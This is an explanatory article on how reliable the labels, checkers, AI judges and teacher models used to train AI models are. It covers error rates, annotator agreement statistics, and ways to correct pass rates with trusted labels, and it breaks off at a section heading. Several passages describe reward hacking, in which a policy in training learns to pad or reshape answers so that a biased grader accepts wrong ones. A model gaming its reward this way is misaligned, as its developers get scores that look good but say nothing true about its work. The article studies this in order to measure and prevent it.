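# Reliability of supervision signals used to train AI models

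## What is a supervision signal, and what can be wrong with it?

A supervision signal is any label, verdict, score or target output that developers train an AI model to match or maximise. Language models first learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. Developers use supervision signals mainly after that, in post-training, which turns the text predictor into a system that answers questions or writes working code. Nobody can write down "a helpful answer" as a formula, so developers use a stand-in they can collect in bulk, such as a contractor's ranking, a string comparison or another model's grade. Whoever or whatever produces the signal is its source, and the model in training is the learner. Every source makes mistakes, and ordinary training procedures treat a mistaken signal the same as a correct one.

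### Five sources and the training they feed

Annotators are people who write or grade answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, using what became the standard arrangement. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations, which went into a dataset of about 13,000 prompts, and ranked between four and nine machine-written answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. The demonstrations are used for supervised fine-tuning, in which training adjusts the learner's parameters to make each token of the contractor's answer more probable. If a demonstration contains an error, the learner learns to imitate the error too.

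The rankings feed a reward model, a second model that gives each answer a numerical score. Its training assumes that the chance of an annotator preferring answer 1 to answer 2 depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

If the reward model scores one answer two points above another, it predicts that the annotator will pick the higher-scored answer about 88% of the time. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the learner then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The annotators never read most of these answers, and their judgment reaches the learner only through the reward model, which imitates it.

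A checker is a program that grades by rule. It compares a final answer with a reference, runs code against tests, or verifies a formal proof. Checkers supply the rewards in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the usual method for training models on mathematics and code. Many other tasks are hard to grade by rule. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of creative writing and open-ended questions, where several outcomes may be valid. For such tasks, developers often use a judge, a language model prompted or trained to grade answers. A judge can supply rewards, as a checker does, or compare answers in place of annotators.

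The fifth source is a teacher model. In distillation, a student model learns to match the teacher's outputs or token probabilities. The probabilities give information about every token in an answer, while a checker gives only one verdict on the whole answer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025, revised September 2026) describes a recipe shared by several recent models, in which developers train a set of specialist teachers, each in its own domain, and then merge their skills into one student. Kimi K3 had nine such specialists, and DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra each had more than ten. The merging is on-policy, meaning that the teachers' signal applies to answers sampled from the current student. Because the specialists themselves learned through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, a checker's mistake can pass through them to the final student.

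### How a score changes the learner

In reinforcement learning, the learner is called a policy, which is a function that takes a prompt and assigns a probability to every possible answer. An answer sampled from the policy is called a rollout. The policy learns from grades on its own rollouts, without example answers to copy, so what it can learn depends on what it already sometimes produces.

A widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), turns grades into updates by comparing attempts at the same problem. The policy produces a group of G rollouts, the source gives each a reward r, and the advantage of rollout i is

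Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The update makes rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If a checker accepts one rollout out of eight, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the accepted rollout gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each of the others gets about −0.38. If the checker accepts four of the eight, the advantages are +1 and −1. An accepted rollout therefore counts for more when acceptances are rare. Lambert describes a variant that drops the division by the standard deviation for this reason, though it learns somewhat less from hard problems that the policy has only just begun to solve.

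This arithmetic determines how much a scoring error affects training. If a source scores every answer half a point too high, the mean also rises by half a point and the advantages don't change. If all eight rollouts get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the problem. But if the policy fails a problem eight times and the checker wrongly accepts one attempt, that attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it had been correct.

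Developers often add a brake. The KL penalty subtracts from the reward a measure of how far the policy has drifted from a reference model, usually the one it started as:

objective = average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average over the policy's own answers of log(policy's probability ÷ reference's probability). It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows large when the policy often gives answers that the reference would hardly ever give. A larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point. Ouyang and colleagues applied the penalty at every token to keep the policy from over-optimising against the reward model. The penalty also discourages the policy from moving towards answers that really are better.

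A brake is necessary because the proxy reward, which the policy trains on, differs from the true reward, which its designers intend. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) counts the "verifiable" rewards used in RLVR as proxies too, because checkers for mathematics usually ignore the intermediate steps and can misread the final answer, and no set of unit tests covers everything a program might do.

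### Counting errors, and sorting them

For a source that accepts or rejects, there are four possible cases.

| | Source accepts | Source rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is right** | true positive | false negative |
| **Answer is wrong** | false positive | true negative |

The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the source accepts, or false positives divided by the total of the bottom row. The false negative rate is the share of right answers that it rejects, or false negatives divided by the total of the top row. Accuracy combines both rows, so it depends on the share of answers that are right. If 90% of the answers are right, a source that accepts every answer is 90% accurate, even though its false positive rate is 100%.

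None of these numbers shows where the errors fall. Noise is error that does not depend on an answer's content, given its true quality, as when an annotator misclicks. Bias is error that depends on some property of the item or answer, such as its length, topic or author. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) make essentially this distinction in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, calling the two kinds "random" and "systematic". They add that the false positive and false negative rates stay constant throughout training under noise, because nothing the policy does can affect them, but can change under bias, because the policy may learn to produce or avoid whatever triggers the error.

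Some biases give the policy nothing to exploit. For example, a checker that rejects right answers in an unfamiliar format withholds reward, and the policy may learn to write in another format. Other biases lead a checker to accept wrong answers that the policy cannot or does not learn to aim for. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports a case in which programming tests let some incorrect programs through. This inflated the reward during training, but accuracy on held-out problems did not suffer, and the share of programs wrongly accepted did not grow over 800 training steps. Such a bias can still do damage. An answer key that is wrong about certain questions will teach the policy wrong answers to them.

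An error is exploitable when the supervision source is biased toward accepting wrong answers and the learner can trigger that bias often enough to be rewarded for it. Whether an error is exploitable therefore depends on both the source and the learner. Egashira and colleagues made a checker accept any answer containing the word "python". This ruined the training of two base models, but an instruction-tuned model never wrote the word, so the checker never wrongly accepted its answers. Shang and colleagues prove, for a simplified class of policies, that wrong rewards have a negligible effect on what a policy learns if they are given to answers that the starting policy is very unlikely to produce.

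In supervised fine-tuning the learner generates nothing, so it cannot search for errors in this way. Annotators' biases can still become exploitable later. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that annotators' state while they work can bias their preferences in a consistent direction, and that annotators working under the same conditions can share that bias. A reward model would probably learn to score certain words or tones more highly as a result, and the policy could then optimise for them.

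### Two graders, both 90% accurate

An invented example shows what accuracy leaves out. Two graders mark 100 answers to mathematics problems, 50 right and 50 wrong. Twenty of the answers are long, and half of those are right, so length is unrelated to correctness before grading. One grader always knows the right verdict but flips it at random in one case out of ten. The other grades short answers perfectly and accepts every long one.

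| | Random grader | Length grader |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers rejected, of 50 | 5 | 0 |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 50 | 5 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 0% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 20% |
| Average reward, right answers | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Average reward, wrong answers | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Average reward, short answers | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average reward, long answers | 0.5 | 1.0 |

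The random grader's figures are expected averages. Being right adds 0.8 of a point under either grader, so they look equally good on that measure too. They differ in the last two rows. Length doesn't affect the average reward under the random grader, but under the length grader, a policy that switches from short answers to long ones doubles its average reward without solving any more problems. Padding a wrong answer raises its reward exactly as much as correcting it would, and padding is usually easier.

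Suppose the policy makes a group of four attempts at a problem: one short and right, two short and wrong, and one long and wrong. The length grader awards 1, 0, 0 and 1. The advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1, so the update reinforces the long wrong answer as strongly as the right one. The random grader will sometimes make the same mistake on the same group, but its next error is as likely to be on a short answer as on a long one, so over many groups it consistently rewards only correctness.

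Now suppose the policy has learned to make every answer long, and half are still right. The random grader is still 90% accurate. The length grader accepts all 100 answers, so its accuracy has dropped to 50% and its false positive rate has risen to 100%. Learning from the length grader has also stopped, because every rollout in every group gets the same reward. An audit before training would have missed this unless somebody had broken the errors down by length.

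A real policy would probably find the loophole, but not every length bias is so easy to exploit. Egashira and colleagues tested checkers that wrongly accepted answers to arithmetic problems whenever their length fell inside a set interval. In most of these runs, the policy had trouble getting its answers into the interval, and the false positive rate stayed below 30%. The rate rose to around 50% in some runs, mostly with wider intervals. Intervals near 300 did more harm than others, probably because policies trained with an error-free checker also settle at about that length. A rule that accepts everything above a threshold should be among the easier ones to exploit, because the policy can't overshoot it. More generally, *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) found that, at the same overall error rate, errors tied to the policy's own behaviour did substantially more harm than independent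 ones.

### Right by what standard?

The example assumed that each answer is either right or wrong, which is sometimes a safe assumption. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) tests mathematics checkers by rewriting the reference answer in an equivalent form. If a checker rejects the rewrite, that is a false negative, and nobody needs to judge whether the answer was correct. But the resulting accuracy figure applies to only one configuration of the checker, and studies almost never report that configuration.

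In other cases the error rate depends on what counts as right. Suppose that eight of the 50 right answers above reached the correct result through faulty steps that happened to cancel out. If only the final answer matters, a checker that compares final answers perfectly makes no errors. If the designers want valid reasoning, as Gupta and Joshi point out, those eight acceptances are false positives. There are then 58 wrong answers, and the same verdicts give a false positive rate of 14% (8 of 58).

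Errors are harder to define in matters of taste, because there may be no stricter standard to check labels against. Ouyang and colleagues' annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time, but the other 27% is not an error rate, since two people can prefer different poems without either being mistaken. To measure errors, researchers have to choose trusted labels, which they treat as correct for the purpose. If they choose the majority vote, a dissenting annotator is wrong by definition, but if they choose the preference of the user who asked for the poem, the majority may be wrong. Ouyang and colleagues say they aligned their model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and warn that a labeller who reads only the prompt may misjudge what its writer wanted.

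## How is a signal's error measured, with and without trusted labels?

Trusted labels usually come from experts, who are expensive. An oncologist's labelling can cost up to $500 an hour (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, *Metric Match*, 2026). Developers therefore often start with measurements that need no trusted labels. These can show that a source makes mistakes, but they give an error rate only under strong assumptions.

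### Asking the same source twice

The easiest check is to repeat a question and count how often the verdict changes. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini, judging pairs of answers at temperature 1 (a setting at which a model's output varies from run to run), flipped 8% of its verdicts. If only one answer in each pair can be better, one of two conflicting verdicts must be wrong, so a judge that contradicts itself on 8% of pairs is wrong at least 4% of the time on average.

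A signal can give the same results on every repetition and still have any error rate. The length grader in the earlier example would accept the same long, wrong answers every time. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter, compares such a signal to a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. Perfect consistency may also just result from setting the model's sampling temperature to zero, which removes most of the random variation.

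We learn more from repeating the question if we change something irrelevant in between. If a judge tends to favour whichever answer it sees first, swapping the order will make it contradict itself. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, change the judge's prompt instead, by adding typos, inserting line breaks or substituting synonyms. Each test detects only sensitivity to what was changed. Swapping the order won't reveal a preference for long answers, for example, because the judge will pick the longer one either way.

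### Agreement between sources

With a second source, developers can measure agreement. Suppose two raters label the same 200 answers.

| | Rater 2: good | Rater 2: bad |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater 1: good** | 150 | 15 |
| **Rater 1: bad** | 15 | 20 |

They agree on 170 answers, or 85%. But each of them says "good" 82.5% of the time, and two raters who did that at random, without reading anything, would agree on 0.825² + 0.175² = 71% of the answers. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the raters actually filled:

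κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) ≈ 0.48

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

Krippendorff's alpha does the same job with disagreements:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Alpha's expected disagreement is the disagreement between labels drawn at random from all raters' pooled labels. Alpha is also about 0.48 here, because the two raters use each label equally often. According to Stanford AIMS Lab, alpha works with any number of raters and with missing labels, and it can count a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5.

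Neither number measures accuracy. If all 170 shared verdicts above are right, the raters are 92.5% accurate on average. If instead both raters mistook a confident tone for correctness in 40 of the 150 answers they both called good, their average accuracy is 72.5%, but kappa is still 0.48. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives the extreme case of two annotators who always choose the wrong one of two labels and so agree perfectly.

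A low kappa can mislead too. Two raters who are each 90% accurate and make their mistakes independently will agree 82% of the time. On a set with equal numbers of good and bad items, their kappa is 0.64. If 95% of the items are good, they still agree 82% of the time, but chance agreement rises to 76% and kappa drops to 0.25. Passonneau and Carpenter describe this as a known paradox of kappa, and it matters when comparing kappas between datasets with different shares of good answers.

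### Estimating error rates without trusted labels

With three or more raters, researchers can sometimes estimate how often each one errs without knowing any of the right answers. Dawid and Skene (1979) introduced the standard method in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They developed it for patient records, where several doctors may take the same patient's history and nobody knows the true response.

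In this invented example, raters A, B and C each label the same 100 answers as good or bad. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that half of the majority verdicts in every row of the table are "good", and that each rater is equally likely to err on good and bad answers.

| Who dissents from the majority | Answers | Chance the majority is right, round 1 | Round 2 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
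| Nobody | 44 | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| C | 30 | 95% | 95% | 96% |
| B | 14 | 74% | 68% | 77% |
| A | 12 | 66% | 58% | 40% |

The algorithm starts by treating the majority vote as the truth, which gives error rates of 12% for A, 14% for B and 30% for C.

It then uses those error rates to reconsider each answer. Take the 12 answers on which A dissents. If the majority is right, then B and C were right and A was wrong. If the majority is wrong, it was the other way round. The odds in favour of the majority are

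(0.86 / 0.14) × (0.70 / 0.30) × (0.12 / 0.88) ≈ 1.95 to 1

which is a probability of 66%.

Next, the algorithm uses these probabilities to recalculate the error rates. Each of the 12 answers now counts as 0.66 of a mistake by A and 0.34 of a mistake by each of B and C. Adding up all four rows gives error rates of about 13.5%, 16% and 37%. The algorithm repeats both steps with the new rates until the numbers stop changing. In this example they slowly settle at 10%, 20% and 40%. By then the algorithm treats A's answer as more likely to be right than the majority's in the 12 cases where A disagrees with both B and C, because A's answer is stronger evidence than B's and C's combined.

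The three raters' error rates can be estimated without trusted labels from how often each pair agrees. A agrees with B on 74% of answers and with C on 58%, while B and C agree on 56%. If the raters err independently, two raters with error rates a and b should agree (1 − a)(1 − b) + ab of the time. This gives three equations for the three unknown error rates, and 10% for A, 20% for B and 40% for C solve them.

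Error rates of 90%, 80% and 60% solve the equations equally well, because swapping "good" and "bad" throughout leaves the equations unchanged. Someone therefore has to assume which label is which. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which applies the method to AI judges, picks the solution that agrees better with the majority vote.

The full method gives each rater a separate error rate for each true label, so it can make good use of a biased rater. If a rater almost never calls a good answer bad, their occasional "bad" is strong evidence that the answer is bad, even if they also call many bad answers good. A rater who says "good" 90% of the time, whether or not the answer is good, gets no weight.

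The method depends on the assumption that, once the true label is fixed, one rater's mistake makes another's no more likely. Suppose A still errs 10% of the time, but B and C now err on the same 20% of answers. All three agree on 74 of 100 answers, and A dissents on the other 26. The algorithm starts from the majority vote, estimates that B and C are never wrong and that A is wrong 26% of the time, and stops there because those rates fit the table perfectly. But A was right on 18 of the 26 answers where the raters disagreed. The algorithm has ranked the best rater last, and the votes alone can't reveal the error.

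Real judges do share mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine AI judges decide whether one sentence follows from another, taking the majority of 100 human annotators as the trusted label. On one dataset, when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Dawid and Skene's method was right 70.7% of the time on that dataset, slightly worse than a majority vote of the judges at 72.0%. On another dataset it was slightly better than the vote, at 89.5% against 88.7%, so shared errors don't always make the method harmful.

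Raters make some of the same mistakes because certain items are hard. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, models this difficulty. In its simplest version, a pupil's chance of answering a question correctly depends on the gap between the pupil's ability and the question's difficulty. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) extends Dawid and Skene's model to include each item's difficulty, how well it separates good raters from bad, and how easy it is to guess. But in Kohli's panel, difficulty accounted for only about 7% of the gap between the judges' actual accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

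For judges that give marks, Choi and colleagues use a version called the graded response model:

P(mark of at least k) = 1 / (1 + e^−α(θ − βₖ))

Here θ is the underlying quality of the answer, βₖ is the quality at which the judge has a 50% chance of giving a score of k or more, and α is how sharply the judge distinguishes between answers near that quality. Suppose α is 2 and an answer has quality 1. A judge whose threshold for a 4 is 0.5 will give at least a 4 about 73% of the time, while a stricter judge with a threshold of 1.5 will do so about 27% of the time. The difference in strictness can therefore explain the difference in scores without changing the estimate of the answer's quality.

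Choi and colleagues fit this model to the marks a judge gives under four wordings of its prompt. They compare a judge with humans only if its measurements are stable across the wordings and at least 70% of the variance in its quality estimates reflects differences between answers. This comparison is still necessary because "quality" in this model is whatever the judge's marks have in common. If the judge rewards length under every wording, length becomes part of the quality variable, θ.

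### Correcting a pass rate with a small trusted sample

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, recommend using a small set of trusted labels to estimate how accurate judges are and to find the mistakes they share.

The simplest use is to correct a pass rate. A source accepts right answers at a rate of 1 − FNR and wrong answers at a rate of FPR, where FNR and FPR are its false negative and false positive rates. So

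observed pass rate = FPR + (1 − FPR − FNR) × true pass rate

and therefore

true pass rate = (observed pass rate − FPR) / (1 − FPR − FNR)

If a judge passes 60% of answers, with an FPR of 0.2 and an FNR of 0.1, the share of answers that are actually right is (0.6 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2 − 0.1), or about 57%. In a set of 1,000 answers, about 571 would be right. The judge would accept about 514 of those and about 86 of the 429 wrong ones, for a total of 600, which matches the 60% pass rate.

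The 60% was nearly right only because the two kinds of mistake almost cancelled out. If the same judge passed 30% of another model's answers, the corrected figure would be 14%.

The accuracy of this correction, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, depends on the accuracy of the error rates used in it. Suppose the trusted sample contains 50 wrong answers and the judge accepts 10 of them. The estimated FPR is 0.2, but its standard error is almost 0.06. An FPR of 0.15 would put the true pass rate at 60%, and 0.25 would put it at 54%. Errors in these rates matter more as FPR + FNR approaches 1, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the pass rate and both error rates together, restricting the error rates to ranges that are plausible given the trusted labels. This introduces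 some bias but makes the estimate vary less. It lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that use a single pair of error rates for all answers. A version that splits the answers by the judge's confidence did even better.

Error rates measured on one model's answers may also be wrong for another's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overstate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because they accept wrong answers they would have given too. They understate the accuracy of stronger models, because they reject correct answers to questions they get wrong themselves. The paper recommends measuring error rates separately for each pair of model and judge. During training, the policy is in effect a new model every few hundred steps, so a correction measured at the start can go out of date. Correcting the average also doesn't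 show which answers received the wrong reward.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) skips the two error rates and estimates the judge's overall bias directly:

estimate = judge's pass rate on the unlabelled answers + average of (true score − judge's score) on the trusted answers

Suppose a judge passes 60% of 10,000 answers. Experts then label another 200, chosen at random from the same model's output, and find that 114 are right. On these 200, the judge wrongly accepted 17 answers and wrongly rejected 11. The average difference between the expert labels and the judge's verdicts is (11 − 17) / 200 = −0.03, so the estimate of the model's accuracy falls from 60% to 57%.

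The method also gives a confidence interval. The variance of the estimate has two parts:

variance = Var(judge's score) / N + Var(true score − judge's score) / n

where N is the number of unlabelled answers and n the number of trusted ones. In the example this is 0.24 / 10,000 + 0.139 / 200, and its square root, the standard error, is about 2.7 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 51.7% to 62.3%. The 200 trusted labels on their own would have given 50.1% to 63.9%.

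Almost all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the second term, so another million verdicts from the judge would barely reduce it. Taking a weighted average of this estimate and the plain average of the trusted labels refines the result, with less reliance on the judge when its verdicts are less informative. With the best weight, the interval shrinks to 52.1%–61.9%, about what 400 trusted labels would give without a judge.

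### How many trusted labels can a judge save?

That doubling is close to a general limit. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that a judge can multiply the value of each trusted label by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true scores. In the example above ρ² is 0.51, so the most that unlimited verdicts could do is make 200 trusted labels worth about 407. Their main result is that when the judge is no more capable than the model it judges, ρ² cannot exceed 0.5. Debiasing then at best halves the number of trusted labels needed.

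For example, suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and the judge's verdicts are also right on 90 of the 100. In the best case, the judge rejects all ten wrong answers but also rejects ten correct ones, so half of its 20 rejections are false alarms. Then ρ² is 0.44, and each trusted label is worth 1.8 labels used without the judge. In the worst case, the judge accepts every answer, so its verdicts carry no information about which are correct.

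The proof assumes that each answer is scored as right or wrong, that the trusted answers are a random sample, and that the estimator is unbiased and uses only the scores, without modelling how they depend on the prompt. "No more capable" means that the judge's rate of agreement with the truth is at least 50% but no higher than the model's own true score. That comparison makes sense only if judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. The theorem doesn't cover the 57% model in the earlier example, because its judge agrees with the truth 86% of the time.

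Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and on MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbots' answers. With right-or-wrong verdicts, the gain stayed below two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It was often well below two, especially on MMLU. Letting the judge express uncertainty increased the gain, but it didn't exceed the limit for models at or near the frontier.

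If the judge makes only half as many mistakes as the model, the cap rises from two to four. This can happen when checking an answer is much easier than finding it, or when there is enough data to train a specialised judge. It also happens when the model is weak, so the judge will tend to lose this advantage as the model improves during training, unless the judge improves too.

Another option is to give up on unbiased estimates, as Shen and colleagues do, and as Unell and colleagues do when estimating a different quantity, the judge's agreement with humans. Unell and colleagues draw 20 random subsets of the data and measure the judge's agreement with other AI models on each one. They then collect human labels for the subset where that agreement is closest to its value on the whole dataset. This cut the average estimation error by 18.7% compared with labelling a random subset. The method relies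 on the judge's agreement with other models varying across subsets in roughly the same way as its agreement with humans.

### Tests with manufactured answers

Developers can also make test items whose correct verdict they know in advance. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) starts with a good answer and damages it in one of five ways: cutting off the end, shuffling the sentences, changing numbers, deleting names, or padding it with repeated sentences. The judge then compares the original with the damaged copy in both orders and should prefer the original.

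A judge that simply favors longer answers will pass the truncation test, because the damaged copy is shorter, but fail the padding test, because padding makes the worse answer longer. In a small trial with ten original answers per language, a 7-billion-parameter judge wrongly preferred the padded answer 7.5% of the time in English and 25% in Hindi.

Deliberately editing answers also helps show whether a preference is a bias. In ordinary data, longer answers may really be better. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* tried correcting a judge for length on Nectar, a dataset with seven ranked answers per prompt, and the share of the top two answers the judge recovered fell from 0.58 to 0.52. The reference ranking, which came from GPT-4, also rewarded detail. Padding an answer with repetition separates length from quality, because it makes the answer longer without adding anything useful.

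A judge should ignore changes that don't matter and respond to those that do, but most tests check only whether it ignores the changes that don't matter. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, point out that a judge that always returns the same verdict would pass any such test. They asked seven judges whether scientific claims went further than the evidence, and made two kinds of edit. Some changed only the style, while others changed the claim itself, for example from saying that a method "may improve performance" in one river basin to saying that it improves performance in all of them. Human annotators, rather than a model, decided which way each edit should move the verdict. The judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the style edits, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that mattered.

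Chen and colleagues also found that many existing test sets can be partly solved without reading for content. A simple predictor that used only surface features, such as length, reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels in five public sets. In RewardBench, whose designers had tried to stop longer answers from winning, the shorter answer was correct in 59.7% of pairs, so a judge biased toward shorter answers would get an inflated score there.

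Manufactured tests are limited to the mistakes somebody thought to include. KC notes that BabelJudge leaves out subtle factual errors and fluent fabrications. A policy in training may well produce exactly those, so a judge's error rate on deliberately damaged answers is a poor substitute for its false positive rate on the policy's own answers. Measuring that false positive rate still requires trusted labels.

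## How reliable are the annotators, AI judges and automatic checkers in use?

Large public preference datasets rarely come with trusted labels, so researchers tend to use software to estimate how many labels are wrong. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a program called Cleanlab on five datasets that developers use to train reward models.

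| Dataset | Who labelled it | Labels | Share flagged as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI models | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | An AI model | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

Cleanlab uses a classifier that predicts each label from the text, and flags a label when the classifier confidently predicts a different one. Pan and colleagues counted the flags without having people check them, so the figures mix the annotators' mistakes with the classifier's. Suppose 90% of the labels are right, the classifier is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The classifier and the labels will disagree on 34% of the items, but the label will be wrong in only about a fifth of those. Cleanlab reduces this problem by ignoring cases where the classifier is unsure, but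 classifiers are sometimes confident and wrong.

SHP's 48% is the hardest to take literally. Its labels record which of two Reddit comments got more votes. A classifier guessing at random would disagree with about half of them, so 48% is roughly what we would expect from one that had found almost no pattern in the votes. Many labels may be wrong, but the votes may also depend on things the text doesn't show, or the classifier may be poor.

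The figure for HH-RLHF may also include labels that no annotator got wrong. Pan and colleagues train reward models to score one answer at a time, and 321,600 is twice the number of comparisons in HH-RLHF's training set. They probably gave each answer its own label, good if it won its comparison and bad if it lost. A mediocre answer would then be labeled good if it was paired with a worse one and bad if it was paired with a better one. No classifier can predict that from a single answer, so Cleanlab may have flagged such labels as errors.

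Cleanlab can also miss errors. If annotators consistently overrate long answers, the classifier learns the same bias and does not flag those ratings. HelpSteer's 3.6% therefore shows that its labels are predictable, but they could still be wrong. Pan and colleagues' training experiments do not test the estimates, because they treated the original labels of three datasets as correct and flipped a known share of them. I would read the table as a rough ranking of how predictable the labels are.

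### What does disagreement between annotators mean?

Counting wrong labels makes sense only if every item has a correct label. When two annotators prefer different answers, one may have made a mistake, they may value different things, or neither may have had a preference until someone asked.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the last case is common. They looked for people who contradicted themselves in PRISM, a dataset in which about 1,500 people from 75 countries scored chatbots' answers. Some people had rated nearly identical exchanges more than once. In 136 of 683 pairs of such ratings (20%), the two scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. In 44 cases the exchanges were identical. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

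Ghafouri and colleagues sorted those 44 contradictions by probable cause. They attributed 25 to "non-attitudes", a survey research term for answers people give without holding an opinion. Another 14 seemed to come from preferences that the annotator had constructed on the spot. For example, one person gave a score of 87, and later 54, to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Four seemed to come from careless reading, and one from a real but unsettled view. These shares apply only to the contradictions, and they depend on how the researchers interpreted each case.

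Inconsistency may also push labels in one direction. In PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, the less consistent half rated them about 13 points lower on average. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency isn't symmetric noise. The scale could explain part of the gap, though, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict themselves. Whether removing the most inconsistent annotators would produce a better reward model is still unknown.

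Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hidden Consensus* that disagreement often reflects real differences. For example, a Malaysian might date the country's independence to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. They recruited 20 Malaysian participants and had three of them judge each of 107 prompts. Each prompt came with three answers, and participants could accept as many as they liked. For 85 prompts (79%), at least two different answers were each accepted by two or more people. A method that keeps only the most popular answer would discard the others.

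That 79% is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants accepted answers 65% of the time. If they had accepted at random at that rate, each answer would have had a 72% chance of winning at least two of its three votes, and about 80% of prompts would have had two or more such answers. So we can't tell from the count whether prompts had several valid answers or participants ticked carelessly. The reasons participants wrote for their ratings are better evidence, since some give a coherent local or practical case for an answer that the majority method would drop.

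Repeating questions can help separate these explanations, because people whose values differ should each give stable answers, while people without a preference should not. But two annotators can also give stable answers and disagree because one reads "helpful" as "informative" and the other as "emotionally supportive". The remedy then is to rewrite the instructions, whereas a real difference of values might call for separate reward models, and answers that reflect no preference are best discarded. A single dataset probably contains all three kinds of disagreement, and majority voting doesn't distinguish between them.

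### Does it help to model annotators' reliability?

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) treats disagreement mainly as error. It assumes that each comparison has a true preference and uses Dawid and Skene's method to estimate both that preference and each annotator's reliability. Annotators can choose either answer or call a tie, and the researchers drop any comparison that the method infers is a tie. This happened for 29% of comparisons in the MultiPref dataset, compared with 12% when every annotator's vote counted equally.

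They then weight each remaining comparison according to how much its reliable annotators agree. With their scaling constant set to 1, a unanimous comparison gets a weight of 0.88, and a 3–2 split between equally reliable annotators gets 0.51. They use these weights in one of two similar methods or in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the learner on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model.

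Huang, Zong and colleagues compared 36 scores with and without their additions, across two datasets, two starting models and three training methods. Thirty-two scores rose and four fell, and 15 of the rises were statistically significant. With DPO, the gains were usually one to three points. For example, when Llama-3-8B was trained on MultiPref, the additions raised its length-adjusted win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark from 35.6% to 38.3%. The win rate was 35.8% with only the comparison weighting and 37.5% with only the estimated preferences, so most of this gain came from the estimated preferences.

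The largest gains, of up to 20 points, came from a training method called SimPO on the dataset HelpSteer2. Ordinary SimPO had cut Llama's unadjusted win rate there from 31.6% to 12.3%. Modelling reliability raised it to 25.6%, which is still lower than before training. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so the researchers treated each label's position in the list as if it identified the annotator. Both benchmarks also rely on AI judges, so the measured gains depend on how reliable those judges are.

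### How well do judges agree with people?

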